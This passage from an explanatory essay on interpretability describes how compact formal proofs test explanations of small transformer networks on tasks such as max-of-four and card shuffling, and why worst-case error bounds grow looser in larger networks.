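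They tried this on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation in proofs of different lengths:

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
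|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof has to assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover does as much harm as possible, so an inaccurate explanation leads to a low guarantee. Even among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be better for networks that fit the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

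Wu and colleagues used it to compare the explanations of shuffling. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer's logit is at least 10 higher than any other in the idealized network, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must also give the right answer. If the difference could reduce the lead by 12, the proof gives no guarantee for that input.

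Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, all of which got every answer right. Checking a network by running every input took 2.20 seconds on average. Checking it with their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 percent. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7 percent for the 55 networks that fit the explanation and was much lower for the rest, many of which inspection showed to combine the points differently. The coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0 percent. Wu and colleagues do not conclude from this that the coset explanation is false, since turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices, and they may have made poor ones.

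### Why a contrived mapping doesn't help

Compact proofs provide a good answer to the vacuity objection because the program that checks an explanation has to compare it with the network's real weights. Any work needed to apply a mapping also counts toward the length of the proof.

The lookup table that matched a network with two input bits to an algorithm that stores the first bit had sixteen entries, while running the network on every input takes only four runs. For n possible inputs, such a table has n² entries, so a proof that uses it will always be longer than trying every input.

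A trained non-linear map is more compact than a table, but it causes the same difficulty. Unless we understand the map, we have to run it on every input to find out what it does. If the map has ten layers and the network has three, this takes more work than running the network on every input. For the untrained Pythia models, no map could help, because a valid proof can't guarantee a higher accuracy than the network has.

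This resembles Aaronson's reply about the waterfall, but it also works for easy tasks, because we compare the work the mapping requires with the work of checking the network on every input. Even if each sum is easy, a proof that covers all of them can take much less work than checking them one by one.

The test doesn't settle every dispute. We can prove the same things about the network with h = 5x, with almost the same amount of calculation, whether we call its hidden unit "2x" or "x + 1". A short proof also shows only that the weights have the structure it relies on. For example, Wu and colleagues use a symmetry to check the idealized network on a single input, but the symmetry is a property of the network, not a step the network carries out. Someone who accepts any invertible mapping can still say that a contrived one is true but useless for proofs.

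### Larger networks

Worst-case assumptions overstate the error more as networks grow. Suppose each of ten layers can add an error as large as 10 percent of the right answer's lead. If the errors were random, they would typically add up to about 32 percent. But unless we can show that they partly cancel, the proof has to allow for 100 percent, which eliminates the lead. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer network. When they simplified several matrices separately, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical errors instead of strict proofs.

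Yip and colleagues had similar difficulty with the neurons that double the angle. The actual error was 3 to 5 percent, but their fast method could only prove upper bounds of 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. They write that the bounds are this loose because they don't completely understand how the network does the integration.

All three teams worked with one-layer networks on tasks for which they could list every input and define the right answer. One could do the same for Llama's sums, since there are only a million pairs of numbers up to 999. But a proof that improved on running the model on every pair would have to bound the errors across 32 layers that also do many other things. Ordinary text has far too many possible inputs to list, and usually no single correct next word.
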